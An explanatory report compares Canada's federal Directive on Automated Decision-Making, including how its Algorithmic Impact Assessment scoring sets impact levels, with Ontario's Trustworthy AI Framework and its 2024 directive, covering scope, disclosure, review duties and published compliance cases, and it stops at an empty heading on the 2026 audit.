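# Ontario's Trustworthy AI approach compared with Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making

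## The federal Directive and its Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government and its provinces each run their own administration and write their own rules for the software their officials use. Federal departments decide, for example, who may enter the country and who receives employment insurance, while Ontario's ministries run provincial programs and fund hospitals and universities. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making came first, taking effect in April 2019. It requires departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), for every system it covers. Ontario consulted the public on a Trustworthy AI Framework in 2021, then issued its own directive and passed an Act in 2024.

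The federal Directive is an internal order to officials, not a statute. The Treasury Board, the committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the management of the public service, issued it, and the committee's staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain it. Parliament never voted on it, and a department that breaks it answers to the Treasury Board under internal management rules. The Directive aims to keep automated decisions compatible with administrative law, which requires officials to have legal authority for their decisions and to give the person affected a fair procedure, which must be stricter when more is at stake.

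### Which systems the Directive covers

The scope of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* depends on two definitions in Appendix A of the 2023 version. An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative (executive power that does not come from statute) and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. This covers rules-based software and ordinary regression as well as neural networks.

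The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, explains which institutions, systems and people the Directive covers. The Directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It applies to systems they developed or procured after 1 April 2020 and to older systems they significantly modify. Using an old system for a new group of clients counts as a significant modification, but a security patch does not. The people the Directive protects include federal employees and non-Canadians abroad, such as visa applicants.

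The Directive also covers partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision. A system is in scope if it gives the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary along the way. Examples include a résumé-screening tool that picks whom to interview and a chatbot that suggests a course of action to an officer. Otherwise, departments could easily avoid the Directive by saying that a human always decides, which is true of many government systems.

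What keeps a system out is usually the absence of judgment. A program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age is outside the Directive. A triage tool whose criteria officials drew from their own experience is inside it, however simple the code. Spam filters, calculators that apply published prices, and chatbots that direct people to a government website all fall outside, as does a generative AI model that summarizes an unclassified news article for colleagues. A department can therefore run a very advanced model with no AIA and still need one for a modest scoring formula. (Ontario's directive works from a narrower trigger, a definition of an AI system.)

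Some large parts of the federal state are exempt from the Directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several benefits, is exempt because of its founding Act. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not. National security systems are exempt too, as they were in the 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The government now asks, but does not require, departments that use these systems in administrative decisions to meet every requirement that would not harm national security. Research and testing are exempt until they affect real people. A pilot counts as production once its outputs contribute to decisions about even some clients.

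### How the AIA turns answers into a level

The questionnaire has two halves. One measures risk and the other measures what the department has done about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, gives these weights:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
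| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. The department deducts 15% from this score if it has earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: I (little to no impact) for 0 to 25%, II (moderate) for 26 to 50%, III (high) for 51 to 75%, and IV (very high) for 76 to 100%.

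A system with a raw score of 90 is at level III, because 90 is 53% of 169. If it earns at least 62 mitigation points (80% of 77 is 61.6), the 15% deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to level II. At level III, a human must make the final decision and the deputy head (the department's most senior official) must approve the system before it runs, but neither requirement applies at level II. Both levels require review by one outside expert.

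The deduction is all or nothing, so the same system with 61 mitigation points gets none. On these figures, the deduction can lower the level for raw scores of roughly 44 to 49 (II to I), 87 to 99 (III to II) and 129 to 149 (IV to III). A system that reaches the mitigation threshold stays at level IV only if it scores nearly nine-tenths of the available risk points.

The data questions carry more points than the impact questions, and severe consequences for the people affected cannot put a system at level III without points from the questions about its data, design or setting. A system with the maximum score on both impact and decision type, and no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%, and sit at level II. This is an extreme case, since any real system would score points in other areas.

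A department that cannot answer a question is told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is not cautious for risk questions, where a department that doesn't know whether a danger exists gets the same score as one that gives the most reassuring answer. However, the Secretariat tells departments to complete the AIA twice, at the start of design and again before launch, when the team should know much more. The department publishes the second set of results.

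### The amendments of 2021, 2023 and 2025

The safeguards required at each impact level have changed several times because the Directive is reviewed on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation deck, summarizes these reviews. The first led to the 2021 changes, which clarified requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality assurance. The second produced guidance for departments.

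The third review went further. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) informed deputy heads that from April 2023 the Directive also covered internal services, such as hiring and the security screening of employees. The amendments tightened the rules on bias testing and explanations, and required departments to publish both the AIA and the findings of the peer review before a system's launch. The 2021 text had required departments to complete the AIA before production but set no such deadline for releasing the results. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, had listed this gap among the problems to fix. The wording also changed. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* proposed replacing "Canadians" with broader terms such as "clients", which suits a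 directive that governs many decisions about foreigners.

The fourth review led to the version in force since June 2025. The review's stated themes were better implementation, stronger protection for clients and a fuller assessment of impacts, with particular attention to human rights and people with disabilities. Officials also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as emotion recognition and social scoring, but meant to put it in the Directive on Service and Digital. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the new version, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada.

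The questionnaire grew along with the Directive. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's AIA page listed 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions; there are now 65 and 41.

### What each level requires

At every impact level, departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. They must also test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch and check that the data are relevant and up to date, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes. The remaining duties depend on the impact level. The table compares the 2023 rules with the changes officials proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Gender-based Analysis Plus, in the fourth row, is the federal method for assessing how a measure affects people of different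 genders, ages, races, abilities and so on.

| Duty | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None at I. Plain-language notice at II. At III and IV, also public documentation of how the system works, its training data and any audits | Plain-language notice at every level. At III and IV it must also direct people to the published explanation |
| Explanation | At I, a general public explanation. From II, an individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action | Same split. The individual explanation must also cover how officers used the system's output |
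| Peer review | None at I, at least one expert at II and III, at least two at IV | Same numbers. Reviewers must look at the AIA as well as the system |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | From II | From II, with more detail on different population groups and on gaps in the data |
| Human involvement | Not necessary at I and II. At III and IV, defined points of human intervention and a human final decision | Same split, but humans must be able to override the system at every level |
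| Approval to operate | None at I and II, deputy head at III, Treasury Board at IV | Responsible assistant deputy minister at I and II, otherwise the same |
| Publication of the AIA | Before launch, at every level | Before launch, at every level, with approval by the responsible senior official |

The Treasury Board changed the draft before adopting it. Peer review moved from subsection 6.3.6 in the draft to 6.3.7 in the Directive now in force, and later subsections moved too. Much of the draft's structure survived. According to the current AIA page, departments are to approve their AIAs as well as update them, and the page cites a second reporting subsection, 6.5.2, that was not in the 2023 text. AIAs are still published on the Open Government Portal, and human involvement still increases with the level. The draft also differs from the 2023 text on whether people must be given notice at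 level I and on who, if anyone, must approve a system at levels I and II. The current guides do not show which version was adopted on either point.

Peer review is the clearest of the current duties because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes it step by step. The department chooses the reviewer, who may come from another government body, a university, a civil society organization or a private firm, and who normally needs five years of relevant experience. The reviewer first checks the AIA answers against the evidence and confirms the impact level. If something does not match, the review should stop until the department has dealt with it. Level IV systems require at least two independent reports. The reviewer cannot veto a system. Before launch, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program considers the report, and the department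 must publish it or a plain-language summary. The guide encourages but does not require departments to publish their response.

Each department scores its own system, and outside review of that score starts at level II. If a department mistakenly scores a system at level I, no outside reviewer checks the score, and the error may go unnoticed.

### Evidence on compliance

Kaye (2024), in the World Privacy Forum report *AI Governance on the Ground*, lists the federal employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among those that have used the AIA process. The Open Government Portal has AIAs for a border agency smartphone app that uses facial recognition and for an immigration project on visitor records. Other records there cover tools for processing privately sponsored refugee applications and a staffing pilot at the Treasury Board Secretariat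 itself.

It is much harder to say how many systems should have an AIA. In November 2025 the government released its first AI Register, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 systems in it, from 42 institutions. They found that 86% were for internal use. The Directive can still apply to internal systems, because a tool that only officers see can shape a decision about a client, and hiring tools have been in scope since 2023. But many of the registered systems without an AIA probably support no administrative decision, so a missing AIA is not necessarily a breach. The register, as Das and colleagues describe it, can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the fields they list for each entry include the developer, the data sources and the primary users, but not an impact level.

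The register also draws partly on the disclosures one might want to check against it. According to the OECD's entry on it, officials compiled the first version from existing sources, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Das and colleagues object more to the entries' omission of the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty involved in running a system. They argue that the register presents AI as reliable tools rather than as decision-making that people can contest. An AIA includes questions about some of this, such as the officer's role and how people can challenge a decision, so the quality of the answers matters.

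One published example, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning model used in employment insurance, is not encouraging. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. There are about 300,000 recalculations each year, and the number passed 1.7 million in the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the program can close the "no change" cases and officers can concentrate on the rest. The model scored 30 raw points on an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at level I. Under the rules at the time, level I did not require notice, peer review or Gender-based Analysis Plus.

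The department rated every impact on claimants as little to none. It also reported that the model is right about 90% of the time when it identifies claims with no change, and that in the worst case the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more money. As safeguards, staff make random manual checks and an officer recalculates the claim if the claimant asks about the file, though a claimant who has had no notice has little reason to ask.

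The form shows signs of haste. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including why the effects on rights and on equality would be small. It earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other, although it had stated earlier that the system interfaces with other IT systems. It had not carried out a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data, and it had consulted nobody outside the federal government. A competent reviewer would presumably have questioned some of this, but there was no reviewer at level I. This AIA shows that a form with such problems could be published, though a single case cannot show how common they are.

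Peer review does not necessarily close the gap. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the immigration department's triage system for temporary resident visas, whose level II rating led to an outside review by the National Research Council. The AIA rated the overall impact as moderate but the impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department's reasons were that the system only triages, automates only positive outcomes, and meets the legal requirements. The review dealt mainly with how the department had built the model, and much less with how officers make decisions after the model sorts the files. Those decisions matter most for applicants outside the favourable stream. The fourth review proposed adding a related question to the AIA about whether *not* being subject to the tool would harm anyone.

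The Directive's own vagueness may be part of the trouble. Ashley Casovan, who worked on it, told members of Parliament in testimony on openparliament.ca that departments trying to implement it had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but that nobody had developed one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since issued guides on scope, peer review and completing the AIA. In the winter of 2024–25, its wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* still listed guidance on the duty to publish how effective a system has been as upcoming work.

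The fourth review comes closest to an official reply on compliance. In it, the Secretariat set a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch, and that the Secretariat publish an annual digest of these summaries. The new reporting subsection suggests that some version of the first proposal is in force. That proposal would give the Secretariat a signed statement for every system that a department acknowledges is in scope, but it would do less about systems that a department has wrongly judged to be out of scope.

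## Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework and what it took from Ottawa

Ontario began work on its own AI rules in 2019, the year the federal Directive took effect, but had no binding directive until December 2024. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government’s Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the province consulted on a digital and data strategy in 2019, released draft AI principles in 2020 and published the finished strategy on 30 April 2021. A week later it asked the public what an AI framework should contain.

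Officials named the two versions of the draft principles "alpha" and "beta", after the early releases of software. The alpha text, the Government of Ontario's *AI Principles*, has six points: AI should be transparent, fair, safe, accountable, centred on people and suited to its setting. These principles were voluntary, and officials encouraged others to adopt as many as they could. The government planned to launch beta guidelines in the spring or summer of 2021, according to The Logic's *Ontario unveils digital and data strategy after two years of consultations*. By that autumn it had still not released them. Ontario then had "no official guidance" on using algorithms and no clear roadmap for putting its drafts into practice, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario’s Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation*, which records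 a pledge Ontario made to that international body.

### The 2021 consultation

The Ontario Digital Service, then part of the province's Treasury Board Secretariat, ran the consultation from 7 May to 4 June 2021. It proposed three commitments with three possible actions under each, and a survey asked people to rank the actions. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) gives the results:

| Commitment | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
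|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Give people rights to address biased AI, such as rights to contest a decision or opt out | Tell people when they are interacting with a machine or when an algorithm makes a decision about them | Explain how Ontario collects data for algorithms |
| AI use Ontarians can trust | Test algorithms continuously for bias and risk, and check whether they need audits or human oversight | Recommend updates to laws and rules, including whether to adopt a risk-based approach | Assess whether to use an "algorithmic assessment tool" to measure risk, security and quality |
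| AI that serves all Ontarians | Require organizations to reduce potential harms, for example through rules on data sets and documentation | Assess whether to ban some uses where vulnerable people are at extremely high risk | Develop a standard for trustworthy AI and a process to certify vendors |

Several of these actions committed Ontario only to considering a measure. The action closest to the federal AIA was to assess whether to use such a tool, and respondents ranked it last of the three actions under its heading. They ranked the right to contest decisions first under its heading. Ontario later made risk assessment mandatory but created no new right to contest a decision.

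The next steps took longer than planned. The Ontario Digital Service was to report on the feedback in July 2021, according to Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and the government promised a list of actions that fall. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) dates the framework to September 2023.

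### What the submissions asked for

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, made the most use of the federal example. In *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), the commission called the Directive and the European Commission's proposed AI rules "important benchmarks". It thought the AIA was "a good place to start" but needed some important changes, and it wanted Ontario to have its own mandatory, public assessment.

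The commission also found faults to avoid in the federal Directive, which leaves out AI in criminal justice, such as predictive policing and risk scores for bail. This gap would matter more in a province, because provinces administer the courts and oversee local police. Unlike Ottawa, the commission wanted no exemption for older systems. It also asked Ontario not to buy or deploy any high-risk AI until the framework was in place. Above all, it wanted legislation, arguing that directives and other "soft law" can supplement legal duties but cannot replace them. The federal Directive is inadequate by that standard, so the commission was treating it as a minimum. The Law Commission of Ontario (2024) still listed the Directive among its benchmarks in its submission on the bill that became the 2024 Act.

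Others shared the concern about policing. The Ontario Provincial Police and the Toronto Police Service had used Clearview AI's facial recognition. According to The Logic's *To set rules for AI in government*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor who now chairs Ontario's AI expert working group, asked in her submission whether the new commitments would cover the police.

In its submission, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario cited the federal Directive's rules on human intervention, staff training and keeping records of assessments, and encouraged Ontario to build on existing impact assessment methods. The Commissioner also warned that an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is not enough by itself. A department may still need a privacy impact assessment, and the AIA doesn't examine cybersecurity as closely as a dedicated threat and risk assessment would.

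The Commissioner saw a case for covering automated decisions, as Ottawa does, and a case for covering AI. The submission gives the example of a program that checks a benefit application against fixed criteria. The program is probably an algorithm but not an AI system, yet the applicant's rights arguably shouldn't depend on which technology the government used. Ontario chose to cover AI. The Commissioner also wanted a separate commitment on accountability, independent oversight, and a way to contest any error, since the draft actions mentioned only bias.

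The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021) cited the federal duties on notice and publication as examples for Ontario, along with the AIA as a mandatory assessment already in use. It relied more on the European proposal, especially for human oversight and banned uses. The association wanted the law to require a published impact assessment before the government could use an AI system, and to give people the right to object, to opt out and to ask for a human. It declined to rank the nine actions because it considered all of them necessary.

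The other two submissions did not discuss the Directive or the AIA. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) took only a definition of AI from the federal government. It focused on discrimination and cited a 2020 provincial review of the Peel District School Board. The review found that the board vetted prospective teachers with an algorithm that favoured people who resembled earlier successful hires, and that this appeared to screen out qualified racialized candidates. The commission asked for legislation that would also cover municipalities, police, schools and health care, with a public catalogue of every AI system and an independent body to ensure that audits took place.

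Two Toronto research institutes, Vector and Schwartz Reisman, were the most sceptical of assessment before launch. Their *Response to Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) said there were "few models to follow", although the federal Directive had been in effect for two years. They argued that AI is too new for anyone to identify its risks in advance, so Ontario should put more effort into regular audits of working systems and less into exhaustive one-time reviews. They also advised against starting with a general definition. New York City had largely failed to regulate "automated decision systems" because the people involved could not agree on what the term meant. The institutes preferred pilots on specific high-stakes decisions, in areas such as policing and health.

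The federal Directive partly addresses both points, since it has a workable definition and requires departments to monitor systems after launch. But the employment insurance AIA had copied answers and no outside reviewer, which somewhat supports the case for audits.

Officials therefore had at least three submissions that discussed the federal Directive in some detail. Their published summary mentions neither the Directive nor the AIA, but it quotes, without attribution, a passage from the Law Commission on the "black box" problem. In the original, that passage leads into a recommendation for AI registers and a description of the federal AIA, which the summary leaves out.

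### Testing the claim of borrowing

In the third federal review, Bitar and colleagues reported that public bodies in other jurisdictions had drawn on the Directive as a best practice, but named none at that point. Ontario is an obvious candidate, but its framework pages and its directive do not cite the federal Directive or the AIA. The closest reference is a line in every version since the alpha saying that Ontario's principles "complement the Canadian federal principles", which presumably means the short list of guiding principles for AI that the federal government publishes separately. Officials also listed the places they had studied, without including Ottawa. For the alpha version they listed the United States, the European Union and major research consortiums, and an older version of the Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* adds New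 Zealand and the OECD.

Much of the alpha text comes from the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes Canada. Ontario's list of values, which runs from freedom and dignity to "internationally recognized labor rights", is almost word for word the OECD's, as are the sentences on safety throughout a system's life cycle and on who is accountable for it. The passage on automated decisions about individuals follows the European Union's data protection regulation and uses its term "data subject". The binding text, the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, credits the OECD for its definition of an AI system and an American standards agency for its definition of validity. Where Ontario and Ottawa share a general idea such as transparency, rather than a specific rule, it is therefore more likely that both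 drew on the OECD than that one copied the other.

**Risk-based rules.** Both governments require stronger safeguards for riskier uses, and Ottawa did so first. However, the European Union had published its own risk-based proposal about two weeks before Ontario's consultation opened. Ontario shares only the general idea with Ottawa and does not cite the federal directive for it. Ontario's directive ties its steps (set the objective, identify risks, assess them, act, monitor) to the province's existing risk management process, and it has no numbered levels with fixed safeguards for each.

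**Impact assessment.** There is no evidence that Ontario adopted or adapted the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Ontario's framework pages, its directive and the audit by the Auditor General of Ontario never mention it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record offers the tool for sharing and re-use under an open licence, with public source code, so Ontario could have rewritten the questions and kept the rest. Instead, ministries fill in Ontario's own form, the AI Workbook, and send it to a steering committee that reviews proposed AI projects. A companion guide, the AI Playbook, explains how to meet each requirement. The audit describes the Workbook's purpose but doesn't reproduce its questions, so some of them may resemble the AIA's. On one point, Ontario's directive matches the Commissioner's 2021 advice that AI risk management does not replace privacy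 impact assessments or threat risk assessments.

**Public notice.** The two directives are more alike here. Ontario's requires ministries to disclose AI when it is involved in a decision that directly affects a member of the public, much as Ottawa's requires notice of automated decisions. Ontario also requires disclosure when people interact directly with AI, such as a chatbot, even if no decision follows. The federal Directive has no such rule, but the OECD principles call for people to know when they are interacting with AI. Both Ontario requirements appear in the second action under "No AI in secret", so their immediate source was probably the province's own consultation.

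Ottawa and Ontario both promise "meaningful" explanations, but neither the early federal text nor Ontario's directive defines the term. The shared word is weak evidence of borrowing, because the OECD principles and European data protection law both use the phrase "meaningful information". Ontario's promise also weakened over time. The consultation gave a "right to explainability" as an example, in the wording reproduced by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, but the government's later summary replaced this with a "right to plain language". Ontario's directive includes explaining decisions as a principle, but the specific duty is to give people a way to seek information about the use of AI.

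On recourse, Ontario moved away from both its own proposal and the federal rule. The older framework page promised processes "to challenge decisions made with the use of AI". The current version of *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* promises only processes to "learn more about decisions". Ontario's directive calls for a way to raise concerns, but it specifies that the information channel creates no new way to have a decision reviewed and that existing appeals still apply. The federal Directive creates no new appeal either, but it requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, which Ontario's directive does not.

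The federal Directive may well have influenced which subjects Ontario's officials thought they had to cover, since they knew of it and covered most of the same ones. The evidence does not show that they used its text or its main tool.

### The framework today

The framework now has three main parts, according to the Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*: the 2024 Act, the Ontario Directive and an inventory of AI use cases across the public service. It also has the three priorities, reworded since 2021, and a nine-person expert working group led by Scassa. One of the nine proposed actions has clearly stalled. The 2024 Act allows the province to prohibit uses of AI by regulation, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the province had not identified any to prohibit.

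Responsibility for the framework has also moved. ONN, the province's network of nonprofits, sent its *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) to an official in the Treasury Board Secretariat, but the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement now runs the framework. One of the ministry's divisions, under a Chief AI and Technology Officer, carries out the government's AI strategy, while the Treasury Board Secretariat supports training and risk assessment. The federal Directive has stayed with the staff of Canada's Treasury Board. In Ontario, the ministry responsible for the rules also leads AI adoption across the public service and buys some of the systems itself, including a facial recognition service for verifying identities online.

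## The Ontario Directive of 2024 set against the federal one

The Ontario Directive took effect on 1 December 2024. It binds every ministry and provincial agency that uses AI to develop a policy, deliver a program or service, or make decisions for one. It covers systems that officials build or buy, as well as tools that anyone can use online. The Directive defines an AI system as one that "makes inferences" from its input to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a "use case" as a purposeful application of an AI system to a policy, program or service.

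### What ministries and agencies must do

The Directive sets out six principles:

1. AI should benefit the people of Ontario.
2. Its use should be justified and proportionate, and the system should work as intended.
3. It should be safe and secure and protect privacy.
4. It should respect human rights and not discriminate.
5. Its use should be transparent, with meaningful explanations of decisions.
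6. Someone should be accountable for it, with continuing human oversight.

The principles are meant to inform officials' choices. The specific duties are in a separate section, which doesn't cover everything in the principles. It doesn't require a ministry to explain a particular decision or to have a human make it.

The main duty is to manage risk in five steps. A ministry that wanted a model to flag benefit files for a second look would first write down the problem, perhaps a backlog, and decide whether AI is a justified response. It would then identify the risks, assess them and set a risk level, and choose controls proportionate to that level. Finally, it would monitor the system and keep the assessment up to date. The ministry must also put this work through the government's IT and digital governance processes.

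Ontario took its definition of risk from its general risk management rules, which define it as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives" and include opportunities as well as threats. This definition is about whether the government achieves its aims, while the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) scores likely effects on people's rights, health and income, among other things. Ontario's principles do tell officials to consider the people affected, but a ministry could follow the definition closely and still give those people little weight.

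Each year, ministries report their AI use cases and identified risks to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which then reports to a cabinet committee. The Directive does not require anyone to publish these reports, but ministries must help publish a list of use cases. They must also disclose AI when the public deals with it directly or when it plays a part in a decision about a member of the public.

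Provincial agencies, such as the procurement agency Supply Ontario, follow the same five steps but run more of the process themselves. Each agency must set up an approval process based on risk level, keep records of its assessments and controls, and publish its own list of use cases. It reports to the ministry responsible for it and has the same disclosure duties as ministries.

### Who decides what a risk level means

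Ontario's Directive requires a ministry to determine "the risk level" of its AI use, but it doesn't specify how many levels there are, how to tell them apart or which controls each one requires. It has no scored questionnaire. Officials could fill these gaps with operational policies, which the Directive allows them to issue. The Government of Ontario's framework page mentions "additional policies, guidance and processes" but doesn't name any.

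The Auditor General of Ontario's audit gives a clearer account of the existing process. Senior officials in a ministry assess the risks of a proposed project and help draft the AI Workbook, the form described earlier. The AI Executive Steering Committee, set up in December 2024, evaluates the risks and endorses the project, and a council of senior IT officials approves it. The audit describes no score or fixed tiers at any of these stages.

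The guidance seems to go further than the Directive. The audit lists several "AI Directive requirements" that aren't in the published text, such as choosing products trained on representative data and testing them with diverse users. These requirements probably come from the AI Playbook. If so, ministries are working under more detailed rules than the published Directive contains.

Global News reported that Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, said the government has only "high-level principles" so far. This is a little harsh, because the risk process and disclosure duties are mandatory, but Ontario's Directive doesn't specify which controls a high-risk system must have. Ontario's approach avoids the oddities of the federal scoring, in which questions about data can outweigh questions about harm, but it also means that two ministries could rate the same system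 differently without anyone outside government being able to tell.

### Four systems under both directives

The two directives overlap, but each covers systems that the other leaves out.

| System | Federal Directive | Ontario Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-based software that sorts benefit applications by criteria officials drew from experience | Applies. The software stands in for officials' judgment in an administrative decision | Probably does not apply. Software that follows fixed rules makes no inferences |
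| AI tool that screens résumés | Applies. Appointing a public servant is an administrative decision | Probably applies, if internal hiring counts as a use case |
| Chatbot that points the public to web pages | Does not apply. There is no administrative decision | Applies if the chatbot uses AI, and the ministry must disclose it |
| Generative AI that summarizes a news article for colleagues | Does not apply. There is no administrative decision | Applies if the summary is part of work on a policy, program or service |

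The benefit-sorting software is the most worrying gap on Ontario's side, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner raised a similar case in 2021. The Directive probably doesn't cover this software, but that is uncertain because it doesn't explain what counts as an inference. The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, the catalogue page for the published list, excludes systems that "follow set rules without learning or making complex decisions", whether or not the Directive covers them. The page still classes them as "AI systems", so officials may think that the Directive covers some of them.

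The Government of Canada's scope guide explicitly addresses résumé screening as an example, whereas the Ontario Directive doesn't mention hiring. Ontario's list includes tools that only public servants use, which suggests that officials read "use case" broadly enough to cover internal work. Ontario's duty to disclose is narrower, because it protects "a member of the public". An outside applicant would presumably qualify, but an employee seeking a promotion might not, while the federal Directive protects both.

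With the chatbot, Ontario asks for more, although a simple menu of scripted answers would probably escape both directives.

It is harder to tell whether Ontario's directive covers the news summary. A policy team that summarizes press coverage while drafting a program is using AI to develop policy, even if it uses a free website. A single summary passed around the office is less obviously a "purposeful application". In practice, Ontario seems to handle this by tool rather than by individual use, since its list has one entry for a general assistant that summarizes text, among other things.

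The two directives would probably impose different requirements on the same chatbot. In December 2025 Ontario launched one that answers questions about social assistance policy for more than 10,000 staff, according to the Government of Ontario's list. If federal caseworkers consulted a tool like this while deciding a claim, it would probably need an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, because the federal Directive covers systems that give an officer information during a decision. In Ontario the chatbot needs a risk assessment and an entry on the list. The ministry must also tell claimants about it if AI is "involved in decision-making" about them, but Ontario's Directive doesn't specify whether answering a caseworker's policy question counts.

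### When a system recommends refusing a benefit

Both directives clearly apply to a machine learning model that reads an application and recommends that an officer refuse it. The federal guide lists this kind of system as in scope, and Ontario's text gives eligibility for a benefit as an example of a decision that requires disclosure. The federal column is based on an assumed AIA rating of impact level II.

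| | Federal department, level II | Ontario ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Plain-language notice through every channel the service uses | Public disclosure that the program uses AI |
| With the refusal | An explanation of how and why officials reached the decision | No specific duty, but the applicant can ask about the use of AI |
| Published | AIA results, the peer review or a summary of it, and a general explanation | An entry on the list of use cases, unless an exclusion applies |
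| Approval | None in the 2023 text; the responsible assistant deputy minister in the 2024 draft | No approver named in the Directive; in practice, committee endorsement and approval by the IT council |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required |
| Recourse | The department must tell the applicant how to challenge the decision | Existing appeals continue, with no duty to mention them |

The two directives differ most in what the refused applicant learns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text already requires an individual explanation at this level, and the Government of Canada's 2024 draft specified that the explanation should cover the main factors behind the system's output, such as scores or weights.

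An Ontario applicant who is refused a benefit could learn from a web page that the program uses AI and then write to ask about it. The benefit's statute or general administrative law may entitle the applicant to reasons for the refusal, but nothing in the Ontario Directive requires those reasons to mention that a model recommended it. The ministry's answer cannot reopen the case either, so the applicant has to use whatever appeal already exists and find out about that appeal some other way.

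The federal advantage depends on the score, though. At level I, the level assigned to the employment insurance model, a refused applicant gets only a general published explanation. At levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, but this adds less than it seems to when a system only makes recommendations, since an officer already signs the refusal. The harder problem is that the officer may accept the recommendation without much thought. Ontario's Directive describes this danger, which it calls automation bias, in its introduction but sets no specific duty to prevent it. The federal draft at least proposed that departments record each time an official overrides a system, which would show if officials almost never did.

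### The published list

Ontario published its list on 1 December 2025, exactly one year after the Directive took effect, according to the catalogue record for the Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS* (2025). Officials updated it in June 2026. In August 2026 it had three entries: the general assistant, a tool called REGi that finds and counts requirements in Ontario's laws and regulations, and the social assistance chatbot. The chatbot launched after the list was published, so the list probably began with two entries.

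Each of the three short entries gives the launch date, the intended users, the data used and the role of humans. All three describe that role in the same sentence: "Human inputs a prompt and interprets the output." None gives a risk level or the controls the ministry chose. The list also has no field for the vendor, whereas the federal AI Register records whether a department built or bought a system, according to The Canadian Press (2025).

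Ontario's three entries are not directly comparable with the 409 in the first federal register, because the federal register includes intended uses, while Ontario leaves out agencies, sensitive uses and anything still in development. A fairer comparison is with the six key systems that the auditor listed as of September 2025. Two of them, a version of Microsoft Copilot built into Office and a chatbot for querying driver and vehicle transactions, were due for release in December 2025, but neither has its own entry. The releases may have been delayed, or officials may count the Office version as part of the general assistant.

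### The 2026 audit

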